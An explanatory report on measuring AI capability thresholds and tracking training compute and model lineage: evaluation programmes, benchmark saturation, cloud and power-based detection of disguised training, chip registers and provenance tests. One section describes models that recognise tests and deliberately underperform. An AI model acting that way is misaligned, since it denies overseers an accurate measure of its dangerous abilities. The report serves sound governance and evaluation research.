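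Both programmes get worse if the tests run out just above the threshold. Suppose the detection rate drops to 0.1 beyond level 6, perhaps because evaluators had no money to design harder tests. The weaker programme then has one unit of ordinary testing after the threshold and four units of very thin testing, so its chance of missing the crossing is

e^(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) ≈ 0.41.

The better programme would miss it about 9 per cent of the time. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between tests near the estimated frontier and tests well above it. Putting all the effort into harder tests leaves evaluators with little idea of how dangerous models are as they approach the threshold, and in the simulations it delayed detection by about one more step.

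None of the numbers come from real evaluations, and the formula is too generous in treating each test as an independent chance to find the danger. Real tests often share a source of error. If there is a 20 per cent chance that evaluators lack a technique that every relevant task depends on, the chance of missing the threshold can't fall below 20 per cent, however many tests of the same kind they add.

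Bova and colleagues also list ways evaluators can lose the benefit of a warning they already have. Under a tight deadline, a company may dismiss the first positive result as a false alarm and put its remaining effort into justifying the dismissal. Dangerous abilities may also follow an S-shaped curve as general ability improves, staying low for a long time and then rising rapidly, so a record of general progress would give little warning of the rise.

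### How long it took to see an acceleration

One record of general AI progress illustrates how slowly a change becomes visible. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. The analysis used data up to December 2025, some 20 months after the change.

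Part of that delay was unavoidable. The pace was 15 points a year after a 90 per cent acceleration, so it was about 8 points a year before. The acceleration therefore added roughly 0.6 points each month. If the best score has an error of 2 points, which is a guess for illustration, the extra gain has to reach 6.6 points to meet the 3.3 standard. That takes 11 months, even for someone who knew the earlier trend exactly and was watching for a change, so a reader of the index in the summer of 2024 would have seen nothing unusual.

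The 20 months are an imperfect measure of delay, though, because Epoch AI may have looked late. Also, an analyst who searches past data for the most likely turning point will often find one in noise. A CUSUM test with its limits fixed in advance would reduce that risk. But later data support the finding. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI put growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

For safeguards, the delay matters more than the exact date. A developer that based its testing schedule on the pace of progress in early 2024 would have relied on an outdated pace for perhaps a year before the index could show the change.

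### Tests that reach their ceiling

The index depends on benchmarks that can still separate strong models from stronger ones. But leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study drafted mainly by language models and checked by researchers.

As a test saturates, the score gain from a given improvement shrinks faster than the sampling error. On a 200-question test, tripling a model's odds of answering correctly raises a score of 50 per cent to 75, a gain of more than five times the sampling error. The same improvement raises a score of 98 per cent to 99.3, a gain only slightly larger than the error. If the answer key is wrong on 2 per cent of the questions, even a perfect model scores 98, so the second improvement would not show up in the score.

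METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" in 2026, but warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that horizons have been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, they would grow from 16 to 64 hours in eight months, yet tests using the same tasks might give "at least 16" for both the earlier and later models. A running record has to keep such results as lower bounds, because entering 16 each time would make progress appear to stop just when it had become most important to follow.

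The analysis can also introduce errors. In March 2026, METR corrected its modelling assumptions, which cut its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent. If horizons double every four months, a 20 per cent cut equals a little over a month of progress. A correction of that size hardly affects a three-year trend, but it could account for most of the apparent difference between two models released six weeks apart.

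Replacing a saturated test brings back much of the noise that a fixed baseline avoids. Suppose the developer in the first example replaces its test three times over the 12 updates, running each new test on the current model so that the scores connect. The total rise is then the sum of four separate comparisons, each with an error of 1.41 points. Their combined error is √8, or about 2.8 points, and the ratio falls from 4.2 to 2.1. The developer can avoid this by keeping the original model and running it on each new test, although the original may score zero on a test hard enough for the latest model. A model of intermediate strength would then be needed to connect the original model's scores to the latest model's.

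### Weak elicitation and models that recognise tests

Elicitation errors don't average out, because everyone running a test tends to use the same methods. A constant shortfall would cancel in a comparison of two models, but the shortfall may differ between them. If it is 1 point for the first model and 4 for the last, perhaps because stronger models need more elaborate tools to show what they can do, a true rise of 6 points looks like a rise of 3. Scores can also jump when evaluators adopt a better method, even if the models are the same, as Anthropic's evaluators could have found when they corrected the omissions in their early tests. Rerunning an old model with the new method separates the effect of the method from a real gain in capability, which is another reason to keep the old model.

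Models that recognise tests are a more serious problem, because the error can grow with the ability the test is meant to track. Suppose a model gets half its true score whenever it realises that it is being tested. An early version has a true score of 40 and never realises. A later version has a true score of 60 and realises in 60 per cent of tests, so its average falls to 60 × 0.7 = 42. The measured gain is only 2 points, although the true gain is 20. Repeating the test would make the average more precise but would not correct this error. Bova and colleagues include such deliberate underperformance among their barriers to testing, and expect estimates to stay fairly accurate until models become highly dangerous, when accuracy matters most.

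Sarma and colleagues recommend comparing several imperfect indicators instead of relying on one, including time horizons, privately held benchmarks and researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them. They also warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s. Comparing indicators is sound as long as they fail for different reasons. Averaging four equally accurate measures halves the total error if their errors are independent, but four benchmarks give little more information than one if the same model recognises them all as tests and is run with the same weak tools. Records of how models perform in ordinary use would add more, because a model is less likely to hold back when it is doing real work.

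## Can outsiders detect compute accumulated across many jobs?

A developer can look up how much compute has gone into its models, but a regulator usually has to rely on what the developer reports. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on self-reported figures and had no independent technical way to check them. A developer that splits a training run to stay below a limit is unlikely to report the total. Someone else has to add up the compute used in each part, and the companies that rent out the chips are well placed to do it.

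Seferis and Fist worked out how these cloud companies could detect compute structuring. They consider three forms of it. A customer can run a series of jobs, each of which continues training the model the last one produced. The customer can also run several jobs at once that share their results, or disguise training as something else, such as a weather simulation.

### Five assumptions

The method depends on five assumptions about cloud companies and their customers:

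1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can run frontier training, because the equipment costs so much.
2. These companies can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use without seeing the customer's code or data.
3. They know who their customers are.
4. They report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using identifiers instead of names if privacy requires it.
5. A developer wants its model within about 18 months. (A typical training run takes about 100 days.)

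The second and third are close to current practice, since cloud companies need most of this information for billing and maintenance. The fourth is still mostly a proposal. Seferis and Fist see the obstacle as political, because the US, the EU and China would have to agree on a procedure.

The fifth assumption is about what counts as success. Seferis and Fist aim to make secret training take three years or more, by which time the frontier will have advanced, rather than to make it impossible. That is sensible if the worry is that a rule-breaker will overtake the leading developers, but it does less to prevent harm from a particular dangerous capability.

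### Sorting the jobs and adding them up

The cloud company first asks what each job is for and classes it as "training" if the customer says it is. For every other job, it compares three quantities with set limits: the total number of operations, the number of operations per second, and the rate at which data flows between servers. A job that reaches all three limits is classed as "training", one that reaches one or two as "potentially training", and one that reaches none as "non-training". If the legal limit is 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ for a single job, because many smaller jobs may belong together.

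They argue that customers can't defeat this test by disguising a training job. Even with fake activity added, the job still needs the same operations, speed and data flow, so it exceeds the limits.

The second procedure examines one customer's jobs over every stretch of time between the start of the earliest job and the end of the latest. It adds up suspect jobs that ran one after another, jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and mixtures of the two. The customer is inspected if any combined total reaches the legal limit or any combined speed reaches the speed limit. Fifty jobs can be combined in about 10¹⁵ ways, but the monitor doesn't have to try them all. For jobs in sequence, it needs only the series with the largest total, which a standard scheduling algorithm finds quickly.

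Suppose a customer runs ten jobs in sequence, each using 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the 10²⁶ limit. The running total reaches the limit with the fifth job, which triggers an inspection halfway through. A step rule would have let the customer continue to 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

The speed limit can raise the alarm sooner. To prevent anyone from completing 10²⁶ operations in less than three years, it has to be

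R = 10²⁶ / (3 × 365.25 × 24 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 1.06 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

The speed limit is roughly what 2,600 chips of the kind Meta used for Llama 3.1 achieve at 40 per cent of their peak speed. If each of the ten jobs lasts 30 days, it runs at 7.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so even the first job runs at more than seven times the limit. To stay below it, the customer would have to stretch each job to 219 days and the series to six years.

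Job speeds add up only when the jobs run at the same time. Three simultaneous jobs that each run at 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second pass individually, but they fail if they exchange enough data to count as one job, because their combined speed is 1.5 × 10¹⁸.

The 2023 US executive order on AI set a reporting threshold for computing clusters at 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would complete 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days.

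### Where the method is weak

Seferis and Fist argue for this method but didn't test it on real or simulated records. They note that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training.

Its biggest practical weakness is that the search starts from one customer's identity. If the ten jobs belong to ten customers on paper, no customer's total exceeds 2 × 10²⁵. Shared reporting helps when one customer uses several cloud companies, but it doesn't reveal that several customers are the same actor. The speed limit would still flag each 30-day job, but an inspector checking one would find a training run that is legal on its own. The inspector would have to ask which model the job started from and where that model came from.

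Legitimate users may also trigger the alarm often. At the price Heim and Koessler estimated for 2024, a job of 10²⁴ operations cost about $700,000, which many companies can afford. A popular chatbot may easily need more than 2,600 chips to answer its users. And because the published method never stops counting old jobs, a customer with 2,000 chips in steady use would reach 10²⁶ operations after about four years, even if its suspect jobs were unrelated.

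Seferis and Fist accept this because they would rather make some unnecessary inspections than miss a dangerous run. They expect the burden to be manageable because so few companies can afford frontier training. But they deliberately set their limits far below the frontier, so many more companies would exceed them. A better way to tell training from other work would reduce the burden, and researchers have since made progress on one.

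Two other gaps have no easy remedy. Removing the safeguards from a published model takes so little computing that no such search would detect it. Seferis and Fist concede that the method fails if separate sites can train one model while exchanging almost no data.

### How far decentralised training has come

The chips that train a model normally have to be close together. Each group of chips processes some data and calculates a small correction to the model, then all the groups share their corrections before continuing. This can happen several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. The whole run also waits for the slowest chip. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet with anyone who wants to join, cites Meta's Llama 3 405B, whose training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours.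 Centralised training therefore relies on fast connections, identical chips and a stable set of machines under one owner.

Decentralised training is meant to work without these. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two versions: large companies linking their own distant data centres, and communities training a model together over the internet.

A distributed training run by one company would be enormous but fairly easy to see. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run that draws 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it predicts that developers will build single sites of several gigawatts first. A company would split such a run to find enough electricity. The follow-up, *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), uses the example of ten blocks of a gigawatt each. One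 company would own all of them, so adding up its computing would not require any investigation.

The community version is still small, but it has grown quickly. When Seferis and Fist judged that it probably couldn't defeat their method, the experiments they cited had trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on four servers with eight chips each, cutting communication about 500-fold. In March 2026, *Covenant-72B* (2026) described a model with 72 billion parameters, trained in what its developers called the largest collaborative decentralised pre-training run to date. The participants exchanged updates only occasionally and compressed them more than 146-fold. At two bytes per parameter, a full update would take 144 gigabytes, which compression reduces to about 1 gigabyte.

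*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports training a small, 2-billion-parameter model over the internet on 16 separate chips, each with 48 gigabytes of memory.

All of this is well below the legal limits. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, a 72-billion-parameter model would need about 23 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and 230 trillion to reach 10²⁶, which is nearly fifteen times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on.

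The reduction in communication is a bigger problem for Seferis and Fist's proposal than the size of the models. They propose linking parallel jobs that exchange more data than a set limit. They would estimate the limit by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude. For a model with 405 billion parameters and a million updates (a round number for illustration), ordinary training would exchange about 810 petabytes, and a limit a thousand times lower would be 810 terabytes. A 500-fold reduction leaves 1.6 petabytes, which is still over the limit. If a further 146-fold compression also worked at this size, the total would be about 11 terabytes. That is less than the training text, which is about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token. A limit low enough to catch 11 terabytes would also catch a lot of ordinary traffic.

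Seferis and Fist point out two clues besides volume. The exchanges would happen at regular intervals, and there is little reason for a job that looks like training to communicate with the outside world at all. An alarm that required both signs would be much more selective than one based on volume alone, but it would depend on recognising training in the first place.

*Covenant-72B* describes a volunteer project that let people contribute without vetting, so there may be no single customer whose jobs a monitor could add up. Such projects have so far published what they do, so secret ones are the greater concern.

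### Telling training from other work

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had yet systematically tested whether monitors could recognise training that someone was trying to disguise. Several groups have since done so.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They took each reading once a second, which does not slow the chip or reveal the customer's data. Their dataset covers 1,404 runs on nine chip models: 867 training runs, 352 inference runs (running a finished model) and 185 runs of other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. Of the training runs, 421 were disguised.

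A classifier trained on these readings distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. When trained on all but one chip model, it was at least 99.4 per cent accurate on the chip model left out.

Rahman and Tajdari then acted as both evader and detector over five rounds, inventing 20 families of disguise and retraining the classifier after each round. To simulate an unanticipated disguise, they trained the classifier on all the families but one and tested it on the one left out. Its accuracy in these tests averaged 95.2 per cent, excluding the last round. In that round the evader could search the previous version of the classifier for weaknesses, and the improved classifier caught only 43 to 87 per cent of the resulting runs when it had not been trained on the method used.

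The results were more encouraging for disguised training that used several chips at once, the case that matters most for frontier training. The classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of it by detecting communication between the chips. However, the largest tests used eight chips, and a frontier run uses thousands.

False alarms are a bigger problem than the accuracy figure suggests. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of work that wasn't training. If a cloud company ran 1,000 large jobs a day and one of them was secret training, it would investigate about 31 innocent customers for every guilty one. The company could raise the classifier's threshold, but the classifier would then miss more training. The classifier would be very useful as a second check on jobs that Seferis and Fist's method has already flagged, since it could clear most of the innocent ones.

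These readings are trustworthy only if the evader can't change them. A cloud customer usually can't, because the cloud company controls the machines. A company that owns its data centre could report false readings, so Rahman and Tajdari assume that its chips would have tamper-resistant hardware, which is not yet ready for this use.

An inspector's own instruments would avoid this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip and measured the current ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time. Their classifier learned from 930 ordinary recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, to tell training, inference and other work apart with 97 per cent accuracy. They added 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways: breaking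 up part of the training step, slowing the work down, mixing it with decoy work, and mixing decoy work with a lighter kind of fine-tuning.

When Gargiulo and Kulp again held back one class of disguise at a time, the classifier caught at least 99 per cent of the first three classes and 48 to 88 per cent of the last, depending on the language model. Adding a rule designed for the last class raised that to at least 98 per cent, but they wrote the rule knowing what the disguise looked like, so the lower figures are a better guide to how the classifier would handle an unfamiliar one. Every disguise also slowed training, by 28 to 69 per cent. The study used a single chip, and fitting a probe to each of many thousands would be a large undertaking.

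### Why a day of watching beats five minutes

A single meter on a whole data centre would be far easier to install, and it might detect the regular swings in power use that training produces. About once a second, thousands of chips calculate together and draw a lot of power, then exchange results and draw less. Inference has no such regular pattern, because requests start and finish at different times.

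Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research to follow this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. They tested it on simulated power records cut into five-minute windows, and set the alarm so that 1 per cent of windows without training would trigger it. If the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training windows. It needed only two power readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

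They then tried eight classes of disguise at various strengths, 46 combinations in all. In 43 of these, the method still detected at least 95 per cent of windows. The exception was making the amount of work in each training step highly irregular, which hid 73 per cent of windows in its most effective form.

Yet the method caught 87 per cent of runs disguised this way within a day, because it combines evidence from all 288 of the day's five-minute windows. A data centre with no disguised run sets off the alarm in about three of those windows by chance. A disguised run that is visible in only 5 per cent of windows sets it off in about 14, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

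Kimpson and colleagues combined the windows with a test that an inspector can stop at any time. For each window they calculated p, the share of innocent windows that look at least as much like training, and turned it into a score

e = 1 / (2√p).

The test multiplies the scores of successive windows and raises an alarm once the product passes 1,000. A window that looks more like training than 99 per cent of innocent ones multiplies the product by 5, while a typical innocent window multiplies it by 0.71. Because innocent windows score 1 on average, an innocent site has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever triggering the alarm, however long the inspector watches, assuming that its false alarms occur independently.

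Longer monitoring helps more against some runs than others. The test flagged 44 per cent of the 200 simulated runs in the first hour and 75 per cent within six hours. If each window had an independent 27 per cent chance of detection, only about 2 per cent of runs would get through an hour without a detected window. The test flagged fewer runs than this would suggest because it requires more evidence than one detected window, and because the runs differed greatly. Some were visible almost all the time, while others, because of their rhythm, were hardly more visible than an innocent site. For 25 runs the evidence didn't build up at all, so the test would probably never have caught them.

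In experiments with a very small language model, the disguise also increased the computing needed to train the model to the same standard by 93 per cent. If that held at larger scale, a run that normally needed 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would use about 1.16 × 10²⁶. Hiding the training from the power meter would push the run's total over the 10²⁶ limit and make the operator easier to catch by counting chips.

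These results need confirmation from real data centres, because all the power records came from a model. The researchers built the inference part of that model themselves and had not checked it against measurements. Energy storage between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the rhythm, and a data centre might install it for innocent reasons. The inspector would then need a meter between the chips and the storage. Above all, the method detects only a rhythm and can't tell how large an AI model is or whether two runs belong to the same programme, so detecting the rhythm at a site with permission to do some training wouldn't prove a violation.

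### Checking how much computing took place

Applying a rule based on cumulative compute requires knowing how much compute a developer has used. The easiest check compares two estimates of that amount, one based on the developer's account of the model and its data, and one based on the cloud company's record of chips and hours. This catches large lies and bookkeeping mistakes, but a developer could still understate its total by nearly 30 per cent without standing out, because the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average in the cases Erben and colleagues examined.

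Power looks like a better check, since every operation uses energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), who also studied the rhythm of training, measured how well this check works on NVIDIA A100 chips. They assumed a perfect meter and an operator who did the work it declared, and asked how much extra work it could have done without the energy use looking suspicious.

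A great deal of work could be hidden, because the energy used per operation depends on details of the calculation that the operator controls and the meter can't detect. For the same declared kind of arithmetic, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). An inspector has to accept that the higher figure may be honest, so an operator whose true figure is lower can use the difference for hidden work. In the worst case, the meter readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the machine could do in the same period. (The figure can exceed 1 because chips perform some kinds of arithmetic faster than the declared kind.) This was a cautious upper bound, but in tests the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity.

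The worst case occurs when declared work takes up about 42 per cent of capacity. A machine fully busy with declared work has no time for undeclared work, and a machine with little declared work has little activity that could conceal it.

An inspector who knows more can narrow the range. Each row of the table adds one condition and shows what the result would mean over a year for a cluster of 16,384 chips like the one that trained Llama 3.1, if the A100 figures also applied to that cluster's newer chips.

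| What the inspector can rely on | Hidden work the meter can't rule out, as share of capacity | Over a year, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw and the declared kind of arithmetic | 1.16 | 6.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Also: a repeat of the declared work on the inspector's own chips | 0.34 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Also: hidden work resembles two AI workloads that the researchers measured | 0.071 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Also: the chips were active throughout | 0.059 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |

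Even in the last row, three times the EU's limit of 10²⁵ could go undetected every year. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the error repeats every month. The last three rows also depend on knowing the chips' clock speed, which Kimpson and colleagues say no available method can verify. If the clock speed is unknown, repeating the declared work hardly helps, and the figure stays at about 1.

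Power meters are therefore much better at showing that a site is training than at measuring how much training it has done. A record of which chips ran, and for how long, is still a better basis for a running total of compute.

### Customer checks and chip registers

Customer checks address the weakness of a search that starts with one identity. Ansari describes rules like those for banks, under which cloud companies would verify who owns and runs a customer and what the customer wants the computing for. One proposal would have them track each customer's accumulated chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal limit, which requires no access to code or data. Ansari thinks this could work soon within a single cloud company. But a customer can also use another company, and each would then see only part of the total, like two banks that each see only one deposit.

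Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after the 2024 veto of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, argues that checks of this kind would defeat themselves. If only customers above a compute limit have to identify themselves, everyone else knows how small to keep each job. This is a good objection to checking identities only for large single jobs, but it is weaker against a rule that identifies moderately large customers from the start and adds up their compute use across all companies. The limit for an identity check has to be well below the limit for the total, as Seferis and Fist's single-job limit is.

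A register of who owns which advanced chips, and where, would let a regulator calculate the most computing each owner could do. A company with 1,000 chips of the kind Meta used can perform at most about 3 × 10²⁵ operations a year, so it would need at least three years to reach 10²⁶ unless it found more chips. A register could also reveal that several small customers rent from, or belong to, the same owner. But as Rahman and Tajdari point out, a regulator can know where the chips are without knowing what they are being used for.

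Registers matter most for private data centres, where the developer runs the machines itself. xAI, for example, built its own Colossus data centre in Memphis. In such cases the company keeping the records is also the one the rule is meant to check, so Seferis and Fist's second, third and fourth assumptions offer little protection. The alternatives are inspectors' own instruments or chips that count their own operations. Ansari reports an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

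Tracking computing in other countries is harder still. Satellites and intelligence services can find large data centres and power plants, and Ansari adds that infrared images can reveal undeclared sites by their heat. But Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that one state can't reliably learn from outside what another state's chips are computing, so verification needs the other state's cooperation. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort could change this. Their scheme would install special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and set up a shared facility, inspected by both sides, for checking sensitive computations without revealing them.

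That schedule is faster than waiting for a new generation of chips, but it depends on governments wanting to cooperate. Harack and colleagues also assume, to be on the safe side, that decentralised training will work with little loss of efficiency. If it does, inspectors will have to cover small data centres as well as large ones, and a state that wants to keep some of its computing out of the total will have many more places to hide it.

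## Can fine-tuning and data acquisition be traced across owners and over time?

Counting chips and the hours they run can show how much computing took place, but not which model it produced or what happened to that model next. A company may publish a model and never learn that three other developers have fine-tuned it in turn, each with too little computing for a monitor to notice. Applying a cumulative rule to such a model requires knowing its lineage.

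### What a lineage record must hold

The record for each version of a model needs to include the base model, what was changed, the data and compute used, and the owner who made the change. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes a graph in which each point is a version and each arrow is a change that turned one version into another. If the arrows also record the data, anyone can follow them backwards to list everything a model learned from. Anyone can also follow the arrows forwards from a flawed model to find descendants that may have inherited the flaw.

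The table shows an invented record for four companies.

| Version | Base | Change | Data | Compute added (FLOP) | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | pre-training | web text | 2 × 10²⁵ | Company 1 |
| B | A | fine-tuning | chemistry papers | 3 × 10²⁴ | Company 2 |
| C | A | fine-tuning | computer code | 4 × 10²⁴ | Company 3 |
| D | B and C | merging, then fine-tuning | customer chats | 1 × 10²⁴ | Company 4 |

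The compute behind D is 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Company 4 added the totals for B and C to the compute for its own work, it would get 4.8 × 10²⁵, because it would count A twice. Erben and colleagues would count a shared base only once to avoid this. If Company 4 didn't know about C, it would get 2.4 × 10²⁵. The record also shows that the later work adds up to 40 per cent of A's compute, although no company added more than 20 per cent. The European Commission's threshold for a significant change by a single modifier is a third.

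Public records contain much less information. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. Only 67 per cent had a model card, which describes the model. The site's data fields can name a model's parent, its training datasets and the account that uploaded it, but the fields that Laufer and colleagues list include no figure for compute. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, point out that the field for the parent model is optional and that nobody verifies it. They cite earlier research in which more than 60 per cent of the site's models had no documented parent. By July 2026 the site had about 2.9 million models, some 340,000 more than *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) had counted in February.

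When owners declare which models theirs were built from, the families can be large. One descended from IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 members in five generations. But long chains account for a small part of what people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 per cent of downloads went to models that had been modified at least twice.

Tracing a model's history takes a lot of work even when the model is well documented. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced Olmo 3 Instruct, an unusually well-documented open model, back to 409 upstream items, such as other models and datasets, up to eight steps away. The true number is probably higher, since the search could only find documented items. *Model Maps* (2026) assembled similar histories by hand for 15 model families, all of which had public technical reports.

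### Testing whether two models are related

A model's undeclared parent may be identifiable from the model's outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs no access to the parameters. The tester gives the model and its suspected parent the same random prompts and counts how often they choose the same next token, then compares the model in the same way with control models known to be unrelated. If the suspected parent agrees with the model significantly more often than every control does, the test reports a relationship.

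Suppose a suspected parent matches the model on 45 per cent of 3,000 prompts and the closest control matches it on 40 per cent. The difference is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 300 prompts, the same difference would be only 1.2 times its standard error, which is too small for the test to detect.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Between 90 and 95 per cent of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of all the real ones. These results depended heavily on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls in a varied collection that included medical and coding models, fewer than 10 per cent of the reported relationships were real. With more prompts, the test also starts to pick up resemblances between models that merely had similar training.

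*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on other models and found 146 of 160 real relationships, with one false alarm in 2,400 unrelated pairs. That accuracy is excellent for settling a dispute about two particular models, but less so for searching a whole site. At the same rate, a search of 2.9 million models for the descendants of one base would produce about 1,200 false alarms. If the base had 146 real descendants, like Granite, the search would find about 133 of them, so only about one result in ten would be correct. The false-alarm rate is based on a single case, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower. Investigators would have to narrow the search first, perhaps by architecture. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a more cautious answer, a short list that contains all the true relatives with a chosen probability.

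Tracing a model's origin is easier with access to its parameters. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared 21 open models in all 210 possible pairs and correctly identified every pair that shared an origin. The method still worked after extensive fine-tuning. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that may take up 15 gigabytes. It identified the right parent for all 13 models in their main test and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons of unrelated models. With so few comparisons, though, the actual false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3 per cent.

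The tool can also estimate how much each parent model contributed to a merged model. For one merge of three models, the published proportions were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But the investigator has to supply the candidate parent models. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out a model's true parent, the tool assigned a share of 0.44 to a grandparent.

An owner who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange or rotate its parameters without changing what it does, which defeats most of the tool's signals. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that nobody is trying to fool their test. Comparing parameters can't detect distillation, because the student model has its own parameters. A match is therefore much stronger evidence that two models are related than the lack of a match is that they are unrelated.

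### Finding the order of the changes

A resemblance between two models doesn't show which came first. Li and colleagues found a clue in the models' parameters, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with billions of dimensions. When two companies fine-tune the same parent for different purposes, they usually move it in nearly perpendicular directions. Measured from the parent, the angle between the two children is therefore about 90 degrees. Measured from one child, the angle between the parent and the other child is smaller, about 45 degrees if both moves were equally long. To tell a parent from its child, the test measures the angle from each model to the other and a third relative, then picks the model with the wider angle as the parent.

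This method was right in 95.3 per cent of decisions across 176 language models from 16 families, judged against the parents that the owners had declared. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned five models in three successive rounds each, and the method put all five sequences in the correct order. It was less accurate, at about 82 per cent, in telling a parent and child from two siblings. It also becomes less reliable when the change from parent to child is much smaller than the change to the third relative, which is a problem because detecting small changes matters most for a cumulative rule.

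Reconstructing a whole family of models is harder. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) introduced a method that reconstructs family trees from the models' parameters, and reported success on complex trees. When Li and colleagues ran the method on their 16 families, it identified the founding model in only three.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) traces models' lineage without their parameters, using only the probabilities they assign to given texts. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and later versions inherit some of the increase. A child model should therefore assign a higher probability than its parent to one set of examples, and about the same probability to the others. On 25 trees of seven or nine models each, the main method identified the right parent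 74 per cent of the time with the actual training examples, and 56 per cent with only similar ones. Guessing would be right about 16 per cent of the time.

Errors accumulate along a chain. If each link is correct 74 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four links in a four-link chain are correct only 30 per cent of the time. Ogawa and colleagues also assumed that no member of the family was missing and that nobody had merged models. Even a perfect tree wouldn't show how much compute went into each change, so someone could add it up only if the owners had kept their own figures.

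### Measuring how far behaviour has moved

A regulator could instead ignore the history and measure how differently a model now behaves. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, explored this in a companion to the Joint Research Centre study by Erben and colleagues. They would score the altered model and the original on four broad cognitive abilities, and add up the absolute differences:

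d = |a₁ − o₁| + |a₂ − o₂| + |a₃ − o₃| + |a₄ − o₄|,

where a is the altered model's score on each ability and o the original's. If d passed a limit, the model could count as new.

Under this rule, many small changes could together exceed the limit. Suppose each update raises two of the abilities by 0.1. Each version is then 0.2 from the one before, but the sixth is 1.2 from the original and would exceed a limit of 1. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose this measure partly because changes in the same direction add up exactly. They leave the limit to policymakers and don't say whether a model that counts as new becomes the reference for later versions. If it did, the measured distance would return to zero each time a model exceeded the limit, though regulators would at least get to examine the model again each time.

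Measurement errors also add up, because the formula ignores whether a difference is positive or negative. If each of the four differences has an error of 0.1, two identical models would appear about 0.32 apart on average, so the limit has to be well above 0.32.

The measure is deliberately broad, which is a bigger drawback for catching dangerous capabilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend it where a model changes across many tasks, and accept that it may miss improvement in only a few. A model could become much better at one dangerous task with hardly any change in its four scores. The scores also leave out a model's tendencies, such as how readily it refuses harmful requests, though Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding these in future.

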